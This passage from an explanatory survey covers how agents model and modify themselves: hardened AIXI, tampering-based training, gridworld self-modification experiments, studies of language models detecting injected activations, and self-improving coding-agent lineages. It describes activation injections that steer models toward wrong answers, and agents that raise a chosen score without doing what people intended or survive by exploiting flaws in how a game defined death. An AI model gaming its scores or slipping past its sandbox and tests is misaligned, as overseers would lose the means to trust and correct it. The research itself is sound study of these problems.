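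*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes planners between these extremes, which choose their own actions for $k$ steps and predict the rest. If swimming across takes one move, an agent with $k = 2$ will jump in, because it plans the swim itself. For the same reason, it will underestimate the danger of a room where radiation corrupts its next move. A larger $k$ makes the agent bolder, whether or not its trust in its own future actions is justified.

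The Self-AIXI paper avoids the island problem by assumption. It proves that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI's behavior if its policy is "reasonable off-policy", a technical condition about situations that the agent's own choices don't lead to. According to Wyeth, this amounts to knowing that you will swim if you jump, even though you have never jumped, so it essentially assumes the conclusion. The proof also needs Self-AIXI's own policy to be in its hypothesis class, and Catt and colleagues gave no example where it is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, uses reflective oracles to provide one, but notes that nobody has shown that the off-policy condition holds for any combination of policies and environments.

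Wyeth tried to replace the condition with a clearer one. In his theorem, self-reflective AIXI acts almost as well as possible in a deterministic environment if it is confident enough that it will keep following its own decision rule. He has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof doesn't account for the fact that the agent can undervalue actions it would not take, and he doesn't think the theorem is true as stated.

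The island shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent's rule is to stay, and it assigns a 99.9% probability to following that rule and 0.1% to moving at random. Following the rule would never lead it to jump, so if it imagines having jumped, it must conclude that it is moving at random and may well sink. Staying then looks best, which is consistent with its rule. The agent's confidence that it follows the rule is justified, but it never reaches the other island. Expecting to jump and swim would have been equally self-consistent. Wyeth suggests that a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle might repair the theorem, presumably by making the agent settle on the better of the two expectations.

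### Learning the value of an upgrade from the past

All the oracle designs assume unlimited computation. Hibbard starts from the opposite assumption. A small computer can't simulate what it would work out if it were larger, so it can't evaluate an upgrade by looking ahead. His self-modeling agent looks back instead. For each past step $i$, it calculates how well things have gone from then until the present step $t$. Leaving out the parts of his formula that deal with changing human values, this is

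$$\text{value}(i) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}} \sum_{j=i}^{t} \gamma^{\,j-i}\,u_j$$

where $u_j$ is the utility at step $j$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The fraction in front makes recent steps, which have had little time to show results, comparable with older ones. The agent then learns a model that predicts this value from the action it took, and chooses the next action with the highest predicted value.

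If a robot has moved more crates each time someone added memory, this model will learn that memory is valuable. The robot doesn't need to know what it will compute with the extra memory, and it makes no assumption about its future form. Hibbard compares this to chess programs, whose playing strength rises predictably with the number of moves they look ahead, so people can estimate how strong an improved program will be before they build it.

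The agent can therefore learn about itself only from what has happened to it. It can learn that extra memory helps and that a scratched lens hurts, but it can't learn from a fatal edit because it has no steps afterward. Hibbard would force some improvements and damage on the agent during training so that it could learn their effects.

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021), a formal approach to naturalized induction, departs further from AIXI. In infra-Bayesian theory, an agent can hold a set of probability distributions and guard against the worst of them. In Kosoy's physicalist version, the agent also has beliefs about which computations the physical world is running, including its own. Wyeth says the infra-Bayesian approach avoids assigning probabilities to the results of computations and aims for algorithms with provably good properties. He says it looks more promising to him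 the more he studies it. He is less hopeful about updateless decision theory for agents with limited computing power, because the best current proposals take exponential time.

### A clear program may not stay clear

Each of these designs begins as a few lines of mathematics, and someone can read in those lines what the agent assumes about itself. That may not help for long if the agent rewrites itself. In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth argues that a fairly short program for intelligence probably exists, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. He labels this "intuitive speculation" and gives four reasons:

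- The algorithms that train neural networks are fairly simple, but the trained networks are extremely complicated.
- Shane Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself.
- Perfectly compressed data looks random, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression. If understanding is a kind of compression, a mind that understands a great deal may look random from outside.
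- Blum's speedup theorem shows that some problems have no fastest program, so a better one always exists. A commenter explained that the faster programs in the proof save time by storing answers that the slower ones have to compute.

Wyeth concludes that starting from a short program may not make a system any safer once it has rewritten itself. Even a simple program's aims may be hard to determine. People know exactly which measure they train a language model to improve, but the model may contain inner processes that pursue something else. He expects the simplest programs that develop into intelligence to have this problem too. He thinks safety has to come from what the design optimizes.

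One commenter replied that a system could keep a transparent structure, such as a sparse network of simple parts, even if its behavior became hard to predict. Another pointed out that the world itself is complicated, and a program has to store facts about it somewhere. If the source code doesn't include the fact that tires are usually black, the program must learn it.

This second reply weakens Wyeth's argument as it applies to an agent's self-model. Legg's theorem constrains only the total length of a predictor, so a short, readable planning rule can sit beside an enormous store of learned facts. A robot's map of the warehouse could become unreadable while the line that links its chip to its next move stayed clear. But nothing in these designs makes the robot keep the two separate. Even a realistic agent may replace its planner with a table of moves that performs equally well. Such a successor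 might still avoid magnets, but its owners could no longer check by reading its program and would have to watch what it does near one.

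## Teaching an agent by tampering with it safely

When owners hold a magnet near a robot's chip to see how it reacts, the robot might learn something too. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia proposes a training program based on this idea. Engineers would keep AIXI in a fully controlled environment and make many barely safe changes to its hardware. For example, they might stick a magnet to one fuse and let AIXI see its right arm slow down. Xia expects that after enough of these lessons, AIXI will have a correct model of its hardware and of which physical changes go with which software changes. The engineers could then release it.

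A small, reversible takeover of AIXI's planner in a laboratory could also give AIXI evidence that a new program can start making its choices, while the old planner is still there to use that evidence.

### Lessons that come from the trainers

Xia would also reward AIXI for upgrades and punish it for dangerous tampering. Most of Bensinger's objections concern this part of the plan. As with punishing AIXI near volcanoes, he argues that it would learn what its trainers punish instead of what is deadly, that brief punishments wouldn't teach it to fear a permanent loss, and that it could notice the punishments stopping when the trainers leave. Punishment also teaches very little if AIXI damages its recent memories and forgets having done so. Xia suggests punishing AIXI slightly whenever it gets close to such an act.

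Xia also replies that Solomonoff induction generalizes extremely well. If AIXI has been punished as each of eight deadly things came near, it will predict punishment when a ninth does. Bensinger doesn't dispute this, but says that AIXI would be predicting what its trainers will do, not the danger itself.

Xia suggests training AIXI to avoid a permanent loss, such as a fall from a cliff, with punishments that rise steeply toward the edge, up to some very large limit. Without a limit, tiny probabilities of infinite punishment could dominate every decision. Bensinger estimates that the expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn. If AIXI can earn 1 per step for another 10,000 steps, the punishment would have to be about 10,000, and avoiding it might then control everything AIXI does. The fall itself would not bring this punishment, so the trainers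 would be relying on their ability to mislead an excellent predictor.

Xia also suggests starting AIXI in a simulation of hell, so that it expects to go back there if its body is destroyed. Bensinger replies that if the prospect is too frightening to test, the fear may spread to harmless activities. If AIXI does test the belief, it will find that the belief is false.

Bensinger's objections to punishment don't apply to the slow arm, because a magnet slows the arm whether or not anyone is watching, and AIXI can notice this without being punished. But AIXI learns only about its arm this way. To learn that its planner is physical, it has to see tampering change its decisions, and the way it usually reads its own records hides this.

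### An agent that recalculates its own choices

When surgeons put electrodes in people's brains, the people behave differently, and we conclude that thinking is physical. Hutter and Wyeth disagreed for some time about whether AIXI could learn this the same way, then traced the disagreement to a gap in AIXI's definition. The formula determines what AIXI does only after histories that its own choices could have produced. An electrode produces a history containing an action AIXI would never have chosen, so the formula doesn't determine what AIXI does next.

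The simplest way to fill the gap is for AIXI to take the recorded actions as given and make the best choice from there. It then behaves as if a clumsy friend had been playing the video game while AIXI watched, and had just handed over the controller. AIXI doesn't treat the friend's bad moves as evidence about the rules of the game. The cleaning robot that keeps returning to the radioactive room works like this.

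Wyeth and Hutter's alternative is "hardened AIXI", a name that refers to the hardening of electronics against radiation. This agent ignores the record of its actions and recalculates what it would have chosen:

$$a^*_t = \pi(a^*_1 e_1 \dots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is AIXI's policy, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, and $e_i$ is the input at step $i$. The agent can work out its first choice without any inputs, its second from the first choice and the first input, and so on. It then acts as AIXI would after that corrected history. It can still find out what its body really did if its inputs include its movements, seen through a camera or mirror.

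Let $f(a' \mid h', a)$ be the probability that the body does $a'$ when the planner has selected $a$, where $h'$ is everything that has actually happened so far. If $\mu$ is the world outside the agent, then $\mu$ and $f$ together behave like one larger world, $\mu_f$, which receives the planner's selections as its actions:

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid h'_i, a_i)$$

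The expression $\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ means the probability that world $\mu$ returns the inputs $e_1$ to $e_t$ in response to the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. Write $\hat\pi$ for the hardened policy and $f\circ\hat\pi$ for what the body does after corruption. The theorem is

$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu^{f\circ\hat\pi}(a'_{1:t}\,e_{1:t}) = \mu_f^{\,\pi}(a^*_{1:t}\,e_{1:t})$$

The left side of the equation is the probability that hardened AIXI receives a particular series of inputs while the world corrupts its actions. The right side is the probability that AIXI receives the same inputs in the larger world when nothing interferes with its output. Since the inputs include rewards, the two agents receive the same reward on average.

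In the proof, both planners select the same actions $a^*$ given the inputs. Summing the probabilities of everything the body might have done instead gives the definition of $\mu_f$.

If $f$ and $\mu$ are computable, $\mu_f$ is in AIXI's hypothesis class, so the agent can learn about corruption as it would learn any other law of its environment. In Wyeth's reading, hardened AIXI handles computable action corruption optimally. This means it does as well as AIXI would in the larger world, where AIXI can still make a fatal mistake before it learns the rules.

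### Ten visits to the radioactive room

Suppose hardened AIXI controls the cleaning robot, and in the radioactive room a flipped bit changes "turn the valve" to "drive forward" 40% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) The robot makes ten visits and hits the wall on four of them. Its camera shows the collisions, and its recalculation shows that it selected "turn the valve" every time.

The robot can compare two explanations. One is that commands go wrong 1% of the time in every room, and the other is that they go wrong 40% of the time in this one. The second explanation makes its experience more likely by a factor of

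$$\frac{0.4^4 \times 0.6^6}{0.01^4 \times 0.99^6} \approx 127{,}000$$

This is nearly $2^{17}$. A program that describes the special rule for this room can therefore be almost 17 bits longer than the other program and still have more weight after ten visits. After 20 visits with the same proportion of collisions, it can be almost 34 bits longer. For the agent that takes its recorded actions as given, the ratio would be one, because driving forward leads to a collision under both explanations.

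If turning the valve is worth 1 and a collision is worth -5, the robot now values a visit at $0.6 - 0.4 \times 5 = -1.4$ and stays out. Suppose a lead box would prevent the flipped bits but slow the robot down, and the delay is worth -0.5. A visit with the box is then worth $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so this robot, unlike the dualist builder, has a reason to fit the box.

The same method can describe an overwritten planner. If a new computable program permanently replaces the planner, then under $f$ the body does whatever the new program selects from then on, so hardened AIXI can predict that its own selections will have no effect.

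Wyeth thinks the agent would not go further and conclude that its selections never matter, even though the physics of its chip produces every movement, corrupted or not. The chip's output is hard to predict from physics, partly because a chip that ran AIXI would lie outside AIXI's hypothesis class. The recalculated selections, however, match the robot's movements exactly whenever nothing interferes. The agent will therefore believe, correctly, that it controls its body in ordinary rooms and loses control near radiation.

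### From harmless tampering to a falling anvil

With this agent, Xia's training program needs no punishments. Engineers would teach the agent about the outside world and tamper with its processor without destroying anything. The tampering would corrupt the agent's actions according to the laws of physics, so the agent would give more weight to worlds in which $f$ follows from the physics of that processor. In most such worlds, an anvil falling on the processor would permanently corrupt the agent's actions. The agent can work this out even though it can't literally believe that its selections depend on its processor.

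This largely answers Bensinger's worries about dangers the trainers overlook and what happens when they leave, because the agent learns from what happens to its body, and physics stays the same when nobody is watching. His objection about permanent loss is harder to answer. The engineers can only show the agent changes that it recovers from, so the rule "interference always wears off" fits every lesson as well as the true laws do. The argument holds only if the simplest physics that explains the lessons also implies that a crushed processor stays crushed. This seems plausible if the agent has also watched other machines break, but nobody has proved it, and the two sides never settled a similar dispute about program length.

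The theorem also assumes that the recalculation works perfectly. It allows for corrupted actions, but not for a corrupted memory of the inputs or an error in calculating $a^*$. Any real robot could only approximate AIXI's choices, and a better computer would improve the approximation. Such a robot might treat its past poor decisions as corruption and conclude that more computing power reduces corruption. That would be a useful belief about upgrades, but Wyeth could not prove that the robot would reach it, because the approximations might not improve steadily. A reader pointed out that an agent with a rough self-model can quite easily predict the effects of losing computing power, but can't work out how much it would achieve if it made itself ten times smarter and the new version did the same.

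Hardened AIXI also learns about its embeddedness only from interference that affects its performance. Seeing that computers exist may not be enough to make it suspect that it is part of the world. It also seems unable to reason about which observer in the world it is. Wyeth isn't sure whether either limitation would cause trouble in practice.

### Pain

Hutter is optimistic about AIXI because people believed in immaterial souls for centuries and mostly got along fine. A reader replied that those people also felt pain, which stopped them from damaging their bodies whatever they believed. Another reader pointed out that some people who can't feel pain poke themselves in the eye to amuse others and go blind, jump off roofs to impress their friends, or keep walking on an injured foot until it has to be amputated. If so, the human example doesn't show that reasoning alone can keep an agent from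 damaging itself.

Wyeth answered that designers can give AIXI an equivalent, a negative reward whenever it risks harming its body. When the first reader asked how anyone could explain to AIXI what its body is, he replied that nobody has to, because designers must specify where the reward comes from anyway and can connect it to sensors in the robot's frame. AIXI would receive the signals long before it knew what they meant, and would learn to avoid them as its model improved. He thought this protection was wise while the agent was still learning, but he expected a sufficiently smart agent to manage without it after the tampering lessons.

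Built-in pain is better than a punishment button because it works when nobody is there, but it covers only the harm that its designers thought of. People feel a burn but not a dose of radiation, and a robot with pressure sensors in its casing would not detect a magnet erasing its planner.

### Whisky, coffee and soap

Experiments with simple learning programs show how much depends on whether a change is reversible. One of the test environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike and colleagues, has an agent walk across a grid to a goal. One square contains whisky, which makes 90% of the agent's moves exploratory. Miles (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, explains that the effect originally wore off whenever the agent reached the goal. A standard learning method called Q-learning fails to avoid the whisky, while another method, SARSA, learns to walk around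 it. They differ in how they score an action that earns $r$ and leads to a new square $s'$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Q-learning:}\quad & r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')\\
\text{SARSA:}\quad & r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')
\end{aligned}$$

$Q$ is the agent's current estimate of an action's value, and $a'$ in the second line is the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning, like AIXI, assumes that the best action will follow, so it doesn't lower the estimated value of drinking the whisky to account for the drunken wandering afterward. SARSA does, but an agent using it has to drink the whisky repeatedly to learn this, and what it learns applies only to that square.

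Miles made the effects permanent and built a more general model, in which the environment's rules map the present state, agents and actions to a new state and a new set of agents. The environment can therefore add or remove an agent's sensors, change its abilities or rewrite its learning program. He also wrote an algorithm, just-copy-it, for deciding which changes to accept:

1. When the agent finds a square that would modify it, it makes a copy of itself that will enter the square. The copy can't make further copies.
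2. The agent stands still and records the copy's reward for a fixed period, set to 1,000 steps in the program.
3. It deletes the copy.
4. If the copy earned more per step than the agent had been earning, the agent accepts the modification too.

On a ten-by-ten grid with permanent whisky, the copying agent earned far more than plain Q-learning, which had no way to avoid the whisky. In one run, the copy that drank the whisky happened to do better than the original, so the agent drank it too. Miles then added coffee, which undoes the whisky's effect. Plain Q-learning learned to drink the coffee and avoid the whisky, because its memory was intact. When he added soap, which wipes the agent's memory, Q-learning did badly, while the copying agent lost only a copy and then avoided the soap.

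The copying agent also accepted useful changes, such as legs that moved it two squares at a time. It consistently refused one camera with a wider view, because the extra detail slowed the copy's learning too much for the copy to show an advantage within the trial. In a separate file-sorting environment, the agent ran a program that gave it a better sorting method and avoided two others that would have removed its sorting abilities or erased its memory.

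The agent can therefore handle a modification it has never encountered, but it has to try each one on a copy first, because it learns nothing about whisky from its experience with soap. It also relies on sensors that detect which squares will modify it and how much its copy is earning. Its designer built in the assumption that what happens to a copy will also happen to the original, the inference that AIXI doesn't make. Miles points out that the method would fail if the soap also erased the memory of nearby agents, or if a modification did its damage only after a million steps.

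### Do language models notice changes to their activations?

Researchers can tamper with language models much more precisely. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. To inject a concept such as "London", researchers record the activations for a prompt about London, subtract those for neutral prompts, and add the difference $v$ to the model's activations $h$ while it works on something else:

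$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The text the model reads stays the same, so the model can detect the change only through its effect on later processing. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) describes a 2025 test by Jack Lindsey, who reported that Anthropic's Claude models detected injected concepts with low reliability.

Asking "Do you detect an injected thought?" can give misleading results. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found that in small models the injection itself makes "yes" more likely, even in response to factual questions whose answer is no. The shift toward "yes" on these questions was almost perfectly correlated (0.999) with the shift on the detection question. They therefore asked models to identify which sentence the researchers had disturbed. Models with as few as two billion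 parameters answered correctly at rates well above chance. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses a similar test, in which a model has to pick the disturbed item from ten labeled ones or answer "none".

Detecting a disturbance is easier than identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) scores detection and identification separately for 821 concepts, so a "yes" followed by the wrong concept counts only as detection. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites work by Lederman and Mahowald in which models could detect a disturbance without reliably identifying its content.

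A model may also contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected concepts into a Qwen model that had no special training, and stopped the injection before the model began its answer. According to Fonseca Rivera and Africa, this line of work found signs inside the model that it had detected the injection, but its last layers suppress those signs.

The best evidence that models notice unfamiliar changes comes from *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers either set some of the activations for one sentence to zero or added random noise to them, and neither change carries any meaning. All eight models tested easily found the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers ruled out that the models were just picking the sentence they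 found least probable, and found that the Olmo models developed the ability during their initial training on text. Most models couldn't identify which of the two changes had occurred until they saw examples. The ability shown is also narrow, because the researchers had already told the models to look for a disturbance.

### Training models to notice

Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested directly whether training on some changes carries over to others. They trained seven models on 500 injected concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 7.9% of injections before training and 95.5% afterwards. It named the concept in 71.2% of cases and raised no false alarms. Two of the smaller models detected half or fewer.

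So the training extended to new concepts. It didn't extend to every way of making an injection. Fonseca Rivera and Africa calculated injections by other methods, scaled them to the same size, and compared their directions with those used in training. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means an unrelated one. These are some of the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| How they calculated the injection | Similarity to training | Detected |
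|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
| Main direction of variation | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

The model had learned to recognize a family of directions, not to notice that something was wrong. A robot with the same fault would report every magnet like the ones it was trained on and miss a slightly different one. The last row needs careful interpretation because the training data included random noise, and the researchers counted ignoring it as correct. This may be why their models ignored noise that Fornasiere and colleagues' models detected easily. But it doesn't explain the failures on other meaningful injections.

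Detecting an injection didn't help the models resist it either. In one test, the researchers pushed models toward wrong answers to factual questions. This succeeded with Gemma 14.1% of the time before the training and 39.6% afterwards, and the other four models also became easier to mislead. This is partly because a strong push made the untrained models produce nonsense, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also think the signal that leads a model to report an injection doesn't feed back into the processing that produces its other answers. The training also lowered Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%, although slightly weakening the trained add-on recovered some of the loss without reducing detection.

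These models can correctly report that someone is tampering with them and still let the tampering change what they do. Hahami and colleagues' training did much less harm. It made small models better at locating disturbed sentences, with almost no loss on standard tests. But a model that gets better at locating injected concepts may still fail to recognize other kinds of change.

Hardened AIXI compares what it would have done with what happened. The closest test for a language model is to edit something it has written. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) corrupts a model's own answer and tests whether the model reacts unprompted. Earlier studies it cites altered models' written reasoning and then asked the models whether anyone had changed it. They noticed only a modest share of the changes. All these tests tamper with a single answer or piece of reasoning. None requires a model to decide whether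 to accept a lasting change to itself, which is the decision that matters for an agent choosing its successor.

### Can reward teach an agent to design agents?

Perhaps an agent could learn to make that decision by designing successors and being rewarded for the good ones. In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Samuel Alexander questions whether this is possible. He is replying to David Silver and colleagues, who conjecture that an agent that learns well enough from reward could acquire every part of human intelligence. Designing learning agents is part of human intelligence, so if they are right, such an agent must be able to learn that from reward too.

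Alexander describes an environment meant to do this. It repeatedly prompts the agent to use a given number of keystrokes to write a program for a child agent, with a proof that the program never gets stuck. It then measures how good the child is and gives the parent that score as a reward. The environment sets the number of keystrokes because the parent might otherwise write the same trivial child again and again for quick rewards. The proof is necessary because a child that gets stuck could make the measurement run forever.

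The difficulty is measuring an agent's general ability. The best-known definition, by Shane Legg and Hutter, is uncomputable, and it isn't clear that the computable substitutes measure the right thing. Rewarding the parent for typing out one particular good program would teach it to reproduce that program rather than to design agents. Alexander doubts that today's learning agents would produce impressive children in such an environment, but he doesn't claim that computers will never design agents. He asks those who believe that "reward is enough" to show that it can teach this skill.

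Alexander also doubts that reward could teach an agent to write out its own source code. Suppose an environment shows an agent some source code and rewards it for acting differently from any agent with that code. If the code is the agent's own, it can't do this. But if it knew that the code was its own and that the code always produces an action, it could run the code, see what it was about to do, and do something else. He concludes that the agent can't know both, though he calls the argument informal.

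Even with a good general measure, the parent learns only what the measure tests. If the world never alters the child's program during the tests, a dualist child can score as well as an embedded one, and the parent has no reason to prefer the embedded design. If the tests include whisky and soap, the parent will learn to build children that avoid both. It might do this by giving them an understanding of their physical nature or by giving them two separate habits, and the score would be the same.

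## Selecting among many generations of self-modifying programs

A lineage of programs can get better at editing itself even if no program in it has a theory of what it is. Programs that edit themselves badly tend to leave no working descendants, so most of the programs that remain descend from careful editors. Suppose, for illustration, that each program writes one successor, and that careful programs break theirs 5% of the time and careless ones 30% of the time. After ten generations, about 60% of the careful lineages are still running, compared with 3% of the careless ones. The surviving programs might leave their editing tool alone without any model of why this helps, simply because the lineages that tampered with it died out.

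Selection works only if there are many lineages and losing most of them doesn't matter. A single robot with one planner can't use it, but software can. Since 2025, several research groups have built such systems from language models that write code.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The original Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite is an improvement before making it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, a short program built around a language model, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The system keeps an archive of working agents and repeats this loop:

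1. It picks a parent from the archive at random. An agent has a better chance if it scores well and has few working children, and no agent's chance is ever zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own tests and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes its child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts more.
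5. The child joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

A child can join the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. This was useful because the best agent's lineage included two such drops in score.

The system ran for 80 rounds and made one child in each. On SWE-bench, which uses real bug reports from open-source software, the best agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves tools for editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and had started making several attempts at a task and picking the best. Newer models have come close to the maximum score on SWE-bench, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), so the comparisons between runs now matter more than the scores.

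Zhang, Hu and colleagues made two such comparisons. When the original agent did all the editing, the gains came early and then tapered off, which suggests that the later agents in the full system were better at editing. When the system had no archive and always edited its newest version, one poor edit made every later improvement harder. If a child lost the ability to edit code, this system still went back to the last version that had it.

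The archive serves the same purpose as the backup that a commenter proposed for Botworld and the expendable copies in Miles's experiments. An agent never overwrites itself, so a fatal edit disables only one child. Zhang and colleagues also ran every agent in an isolated environment with a strict time limit. The agents could not change the language model's weights, the tests, or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, so they could not damage the parts of the system that let their lineage survive bad edits.

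### Scoring a program by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that codes better will also edit itself better, since editing itself is a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that the link is weak. Some high-scoring agents had descendants that stopped improving, while some mediocre ones founded successful lineages. Their system therefore scores an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor together with all its descendants:

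$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed in the clade of } a}{\text{tests passed in the clade of } a + \text{tests failed in the clade of } a}$$

An invented example shows the difference this makes:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the agent passed itself | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Tests its descendants passed | 60 of 150 | 100 of 150 |
| Clade score | 45% | 60% |

Agent B is the more promising parent, even though Agent A is better at coding. The Huxley-Gödel Machine picks parents at random but favors those with high clade scores, and does so more strongly as the budget runs out. At each step it also chooses whether to make a new agent or test an existing one, so it can stop testing a child that has failed nine tasks in a row.

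Wang and colleagues checked how well each system's way of scoring agents predicted the best result among an agent's descendants. They included a third system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which also relies on benchmark scores. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect prediction:

| System | 60 SWE-bench tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
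| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper excludes the agent's own tests and the branch containing its best descendant from the clade score, so that the score doesn't include the result it is meant to predict. The correlations give more weight to agents whose scores are based on more tests. Without this weighting, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead on SWE-bench shrinks to 0.51 against 0.44 for SICA, though its lead on Polyglot grows.

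The clade score comes closer to measuring competent self-modification because it depends on what an agent's edits lead to. If an agent raises its own test score with an edit that damages its editing tool, its descendants will do badly and lower its clade score. The measure is still indirect. An ancestor's clade score can rise because of its descendants' good luck as well as their good work, and a new agent's clade score adds nothing to its own test score because its clade contains only itself.

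The practical gain was mostly in speed. The best agent solved 34 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 32 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 30 for SICA, but the search used less than half the Darwin Gödel Machine's processor time. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the success rate rose from 53.2% to 61.4%.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew the true potential of every clade could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. Their theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that finding proofs uses no resources, and that every test is repeatable under the same conditions. They point out that the original Gödel machine was meant for an agent with a single life and no repeatable trials. A robot about to overwrite its only planner is in that position, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

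### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a human-written procedure turns the test logs into an instruction about what to change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agents rewrite this procedure too. A hyperagent is one program with a part that does the task and a part that edits the whole program, including the editing part.

The researchers tested whether the editing part had improved by taking it from a finished run, preventing further changes to it, and giving it 50 attempts to make a beginner agent better at grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, a task it had not seen before. The original editing part typically produced no improvement. Agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to other tasks produced little or none. Hyperagents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards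 for robots produced a large improvement, nearly all of it due to their editing part. They had given themselves a lasting memory and a record of how earlier versions performed, which help with almost any task.

This is better evidence of skill at making successors than a higher coding score. But the initial program scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the improvement may have come from fixing the format. The language models, tasks and tests also stayed fixed, as did the method for choosing parents in the main experiments. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) also points out that this limited how far the self-improvement went.

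Other systems change different parts of the loop. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes agents that edit themselves after comparing several agents in the archive, instead of studying one agent's failure on one task. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains that Dream-RSI does the reverse of the Darwin Gödel Machine, improving the policy that guides the search and leaving the coding agent unchanged.

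*RSIFlow* (2026) compared five versions of a builder by having each modify the same starting agent, which scored 48.3 on coding. The first builder left the score at 48.3, the second lowered it to 46.3, and the fifth raised it to 68.9. The agent's tool-use score barely depended on which builder had modified it.

Such comparisons are rare. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies of systems described as improving themselves recursively. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, only four compared an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point and with the same budget. Only 22% of the 90 checked the results of two or more reruns of the whole process, although a single lineage may do well by luck. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), researchers tested the winners of 16 such runs eight times each. Half of them beat their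 starting program on both reliability and the range of tasks they could solve, but three were worse on both.

### Selection by survival alone

All these systems select agents by a score that people chose, and an agent may find a way to raise the score without doing what people wanted. In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) try to do without a score. They select behavior that gains a resource an agent would need to persist, in this case disk space, which could hold copies of the agent or its training data.

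A small language model writes and runs code on a network of simulated computers. If a run frees up space, the system keeps its record as training data. Once the model has produced 4,500 records, the researchers train the next version on those the system kept. Each version is the original model with a new add-on, so it inherits from its predecessors only through these records.

Dodgson and colleagues ran three lineages for 13 versions each. All three used the same procedure up to version 5, and then differed in which records they learned from. The table gives the share of the available space that a version freed in separate tests:

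| Lineage | Records used after version 5 | Version 1 | Version 5 | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terese | All earlier versions | 3.1% | 12.8% | 16.6% |
| Miri | The three latest versions | 3.4% | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| Katalin | The three best versions | 4.3% | 8.9% | 5.7% |

Katalin had reached 11.6% at version 10 before it collapsed. Dodgson and colleagues think that learning only from the best performers preserved strategies that didn't fit together and lost the ordinary skills that connected them. That is plausible, but each kind had only one lineage. At version 5, when the procedure was still the same for all three, Terese was already freeing twice as much space as Miri, so chance could also explain much of the later difference.

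The paper's title overstates what the experiment shows. The model had instructions to find and free up space, so it didn't have to discover that goal by surviving. A version that did badly still got a successor. If the model made the simulated network unusable, the system provided a new one. That mistake could end a real embedded agent's lineage, but here it caused only an interruption.

Dodgson and colleagues also claim that selection by survival makes cheating impossible, but an earlier experiment suggests otherwise. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that programs selected only for staying alive in simple games sometimes survived by exploiting flaws in how the games defined death.

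### Changes that are too rare to select for

Dodgson and colleagues acknowledge that, at the moment of selection, their system can't distinguish a strategy that merely suits present conditions from one that will keep working. This limits every system in this section, and a short calculation, which none of the papers makes, shows how badly it affects rare changes. If a change has a probability $q$ of occurring in each trial, the chance that it occurs at least once in $n$ trials is

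$$1-(1-q)^n$$

For a change that occurs on average once in 10,000 trials, this gives:

| Number of trials | Chance of meeting the change at least once |
|---|---|
| 80 | About 1% |
| 800 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

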